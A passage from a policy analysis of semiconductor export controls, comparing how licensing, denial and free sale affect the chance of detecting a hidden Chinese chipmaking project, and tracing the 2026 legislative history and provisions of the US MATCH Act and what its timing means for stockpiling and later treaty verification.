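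| Policy | Orders placed abroad | Chance of an alert per order | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale, no review | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Licence review, usually approved | 10 | 15% | 80% |
| Denial, some parts smuggled | 3 | 20% | 49% |
| Denial, Chinese part good enough | 0 | None | 0% |

Licensing does best in this example because the project keeps ordering and a trained official looks at every order. It would do worse if the review deterred the project from ordering, so officials would have to approve enough sales for a front company to think an order worth trying. Denying sales still does better than allowing them freely, as long as the project cannot do without the foreign part.

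Denial also limits production, which the table leaves out. A project that gets three laser parts instead of ten builds fewer machines and runs them less. Governments that mainly want to slow China down will reasonably prefer denial. A treaty's monitors have more reason to want licences with a real chance of approval, because they have to find a machine before they can do anything about it.

### The MATCH Act

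The MATCH Act, the bill in the US Congress on chipmaking equipment, comes down firmly on the side of denial. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) gave its aim as keeping adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment "that they cannot build themselves". The House text that Baumgartner offered that month goes well beyond complete machines:

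- A component counts as a chokepoint if neither China nor any other listed country makes it in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's.
- Chokepoint items would need a licence, with a presumption of denial, for transfers *within* China as well as for exports to it.
- Every Chinese toolmaker would count as a key facility. Foreign goods with any American content, or with a chip made using American technology, would fall under the rules when a toolmaker buys them.
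- Foreign companies would need a licence to service equipment at those facilities.
- American officials would write to the heads of companies that make chokepoint equipment and components in allied countries, explaining the rules and the penalties.

The rule on transfers within China would cover the second-hand trade in Zeiss lenses, but American officials have no way to see one Shanghai company sell a lens to another. The rule on toolmakers is broad enough to cover an ordinary vacuum pump with a chip in its controller, but a hidden project could order its pumps through a company that makes no tools. Only the narrower list of chokepoint items would then apply.

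The letters would cost very little and could be the most useful provision for detection, because a sales manager at a Japanese supplier who has read one is more likely to wonder why an unknown firm wants a part for a 193-nanometre laser.

The chokepoint list would be a poor guide to how long foreign purchases will stay informative. A part remains on the list until China makes it in high volume and at comparable quality. That is the standard for mass production, and a project that needs only three lasers may have stopped buying abroad years earlier. Other parties to an agreement might not see the list anyway, because the June version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets the agencies submit it to Congress in confidence.

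The bill has changed several times. As introduced in April, it would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China, named five Chinese companies and given allies 150 days to adopt similar rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Baumgartner's text gave them 240 days. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

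In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include it and two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. According to Faisal, the negotiated text gives allies 150 days and lets ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, whereas an earlier draft had banned such servicing. Faisal does not mention components, so some of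 the House provisions may not have survived.

Congress had still not passed the MATCH Act on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks urging colleagues to act. The next day, IO+ reported a possible delay until 2027, which came from another senator, Ruben Gallego, who considered the bill too broad. The Dutch government had promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and the European trade commissioner had also criticised it.

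Even if the bill becomes law at the end of 2026, its controls on allied goods would not take effect until late May 2027 if allies get 150 days, or late October if they get the House text's 240 days plus its possible 60-day extension. A buyer who read the bill when it appeared in April 2026 would have had between 14 and 19 months to stockpile, and every delay in Congress adds to that. The House text would also expire after five years, at the end of 2031, when a small EUV fleet might just be starting to order resist.

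Foreign laser and component makers will have records of who placed unusually large orders in those months. A treaty body that began work in 2028 would see few new purchases by a well-prepared project, but it could ask the sellers for their order records from 2026 and 2027.
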